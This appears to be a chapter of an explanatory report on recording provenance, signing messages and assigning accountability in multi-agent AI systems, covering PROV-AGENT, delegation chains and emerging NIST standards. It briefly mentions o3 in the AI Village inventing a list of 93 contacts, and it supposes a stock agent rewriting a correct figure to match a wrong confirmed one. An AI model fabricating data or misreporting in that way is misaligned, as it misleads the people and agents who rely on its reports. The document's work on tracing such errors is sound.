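The coordinating agent would expect to be wrong about such a closure once in 65 cases, but it would actually be wrong once in five. If the company cancelled deliveries only when a closure was at least 95 per cent certain, the copies would cause it to cancel when it shouldn't.

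The record also has to show what each agent did with the claim. If the second agent telephoned the depot before repeating the report, its message contains new evidence, and merging it with the first would lose that evidence. Even then, the record may not trace a claim to its origin. If three agents cited three websites that had all copied one mistaken announcement, a record of the agents' messages would list three sources.

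The lineage graph takes a blunter approach. An unverified claim stays unverified, however often agents repeat it, until it follows from confirmed claims or passes a check. This prevents double counting, but it also ignores agreement between independent sources.

### What a record must hold

To be useful to someone who didn't see the original exchange, a record should state who made the claim and when, its source and evidence, any changes agents made to it, and when it stops being reliable. *PROV-DM*, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, provides a standard way to describe most of this.

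PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, is responsible for an activity. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents and data, summarises an entity as a thing "with fixed aspects". The stock at nine o'clock and the stock after the van's visit are therefore two entities, even if the same database row holds both figures.

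Here is how the original oat milk claim, based on the count of 3 March, could look in PROV:

| What to record | Oat milk example | How PROV represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The stock agent, working for the caterer | The claim "was attributed to" the agent, which "acted on behalf of" the caterer |
| Time | Count on 3 March, message on 9 March | Separate times for the count and the message |
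| Source | The oat milk row in the warehouse database | The stock query "used" the row |
| Evidence | The note that two pallets had no labels | An entity linked to the figure |
| Transformations | "340 litres" became "covered this week" | The second claim "was derived from" the first |
| Expiry | The next delivery or removal | An "invalidation", once it happens |

As the last row shows, PROV can record that a figure stopped being valid at noon, but it needs an extra field to record a forecast that the figure will expire by Friday.

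*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PROV model to AI agents. It makes an AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent and adds classes for tool use, language model calls, prompts and responses. The record links each response to its prompt, the language model and its settings, and the agent that requested it. The open-source program Flowcept captures most of this automatically once a developer marks the relevant functions in the code.

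One example is a 3D printer for metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, sensors measure the part, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, and another program scores them. An agent then asks GPT-4o to choose a setting. Each choice informs the next, and a job can run to thousands of layers, so one invented reading could affect everything printed after it. If an engineer finds a strange decision at layer 2, they can use the record to trace it back to the prompt, response, scores and sensor data, and forward to every later decision that relied on it.

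The forward search may be the more valuable of the two. In the AI Village, a complete record would have pointed to all four memory files that contained the claim about the mailing list.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't ready. The test shows that people can use the record to answer such questions, but not how much time it saves or how many errors it helps them find. The record also treats a prompt as one item. If a prompt contained forty stock figures, all forty would count as inputs to the decision, and the record couldn't show which ones the model had relied on. The lineage graph narrows the search by tracking single claims, but it depends on a language model to separate them correctly.

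### Connecting a message to a principal

The first version of PROV-AGENT's software recorded only each agent's name and identifier. Anyone who can write to a message can put a false name in it, and even a true name may not show whom the agent was working for.

A digital signature lets the recipient detect a message sent under a false name. Each agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key that others can look up. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of a message, and the recipient's software checks it with the public key. If anyone changes even a single digit of the text, the check fails. Signatures would have let Rupert, the home-automation agent that stopped trusting its network after a security test, tell real commands from forged ones.

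Identifying the principal requires a second signed statement. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one in W3C's format for verifiable credentials. In its example, Alice signs a credential that lets her agent, AgentX, trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Anyone who deals with AgentX can check who authorised it, for what and for how long. If the three managers who shared an account at the catering company had each issued their own credential, the buying agent's order would have been traceable to one of them.

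The record needs to lead to a person because people and AI agents are held to account differently. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a scientist who knows a decision may affect their future has a reason to take care before making it. When an AI system makes the same decision, people respond by changing what surrounds it, such as its permissions, and accountability lies outside the process that chose the action.

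### Accountability along a chain

Credentials become harder to use when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework of rules for such chains, but they have not tested it in an experiment.

Suppose A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C and may be unable to inspect C's work, so B has to verify it. B then sends A its own result with signed statements about C's part. A checks B's work and confirms that B verified C's. If C's mistake harms A, A still holds B liable under their contract, and B seeks compensation from C.

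In the school lunch case, A is company X's coordinator, B is Y's allergen checker and C is Z's label reader. Under these rules, Y's answer would have arrived with Z's signed report, so X's agent could have compared the two and noticed Y's mistake. The pupil's family could also have learned from X's records that Z was involved. The chain would not have revealed that Z's report left out the warning on the carton.

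A long chain of delegation can leave the user far from whoever did the work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. The researchers also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought, and that a person with no real control may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

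Companies may also resist full disclosure. Y might not want X to know that it relies on Z, because X could then go to Z directly. Y could instead send a signed summary of how well its supplier had performed. X would then have to trust Y's ability to check Z. An outside body could certify that ability, but X would still lose the exact words that revealed the mistake.

The common protocols offered only parts of this when the framework appeared in February 2026. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Agent2Agent had no standard place for a chain of signatures, and an agent could mark a task as complete without further verification. Model Context Protocol made it easier to log tool use but didn't deal with liability. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, included signed permission to spend money but no way to verify the work being paid for. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) mentions a newer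 protocol, the LLM Delegate Protocol, with an extension that separates identities an agent merely claims from those somebody has attested.

Official standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for NIST's work on agents' identities and permissions. NIST sought advice on, among other things, how to maintain accountability for an agent's actions when they depend on a human's approval, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, a trade summary of a software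 company's post, describes delegation over several steps as the unresolved problem. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

### Signed, confirmed and wrong

A signature proves that whoever controlled a key sent a particular text, but not that the text is true. The stock agent could have signed "340 litres" in good faith, and every later agent could have verified the signature without learning anything about the pallets. In the AI Village, a signature on o3's message about the 93 contacts would have made it easy to prove who invented the list, which nobody disputed.

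Confirming a claim in the lineage graph can also give an error more influence, because the program judges later claims against confirmed ones. Suppose it confirms the figure of 340 litres in the morning, before the van arrives. At 12.05 the stock agent correctly reports 140 litres. This contradicts a confirmed claim, so the program labels it red and sends it back with the old figure as evidence and an instruction to rewrite. The stock agent might well comply. The graph already stores a time for each claim, so a developer could add a rule that marks a stock figure as unverified again after a few hours or whenever the warehouse records a movement.

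False confirmations can happen even when nothing has changed. Xie and colleagues tested the default labelling model on claims that people had checked, and 80 per cent of its green labels were right. The published percentages would fit a set of only 52 claims, five of them labelled green, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. On the same task, 43.8 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's green labels were right. A larger version of the default model gave no false green labels, but the researchers used the smaller one because their computing power was limited.

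Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because the program may not recognise a claim it has already recorded. "Oat milk is covered this week" shares hardly any words with "The north warehouse holds 340 litres." A method that compared only words classified 11.5 per cent of the test claims correctly and never detected when one claim followed from another. Missing a link brings back double counting. If one of the three copied reports about the depot loses its link to the original, the coordinating agent counts two independent sources and raises the probability from 80 to 94 per cent.

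Moving from the low checking policy to the strict one raised the share of usable, clean results from 88 to 93 per cent, but the average clean run used 2.7 times as many tokens and took over a minute longer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting short, low-risk tasks skip the elaborate procedures, but they worry that safety could become a luxury that poorer users can't afford. They propose a minimum level of checking for everyone, and mandatory checks for tasks such as handling health data.

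A detailed record can do harm if the wrong people read it. The prompts behind the school lunch would include a child's name and allergy, and Y and Z don't need the name to check a carton. A trusted service could replace names with codes before sharing the record. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that Y's checker processed Z's ingredient list as designed, but not that the list included every warning on the carton.

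Their proposal for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom creates another problem, because the school may later have to delete the child's details. The company could keep those details in an ordinary file and put only its hash in the permanent record. Once the company deleted the file, the hash would still show that the file had existed, but an investigator could no longer read the file to find out what the agents knew about the allergy.
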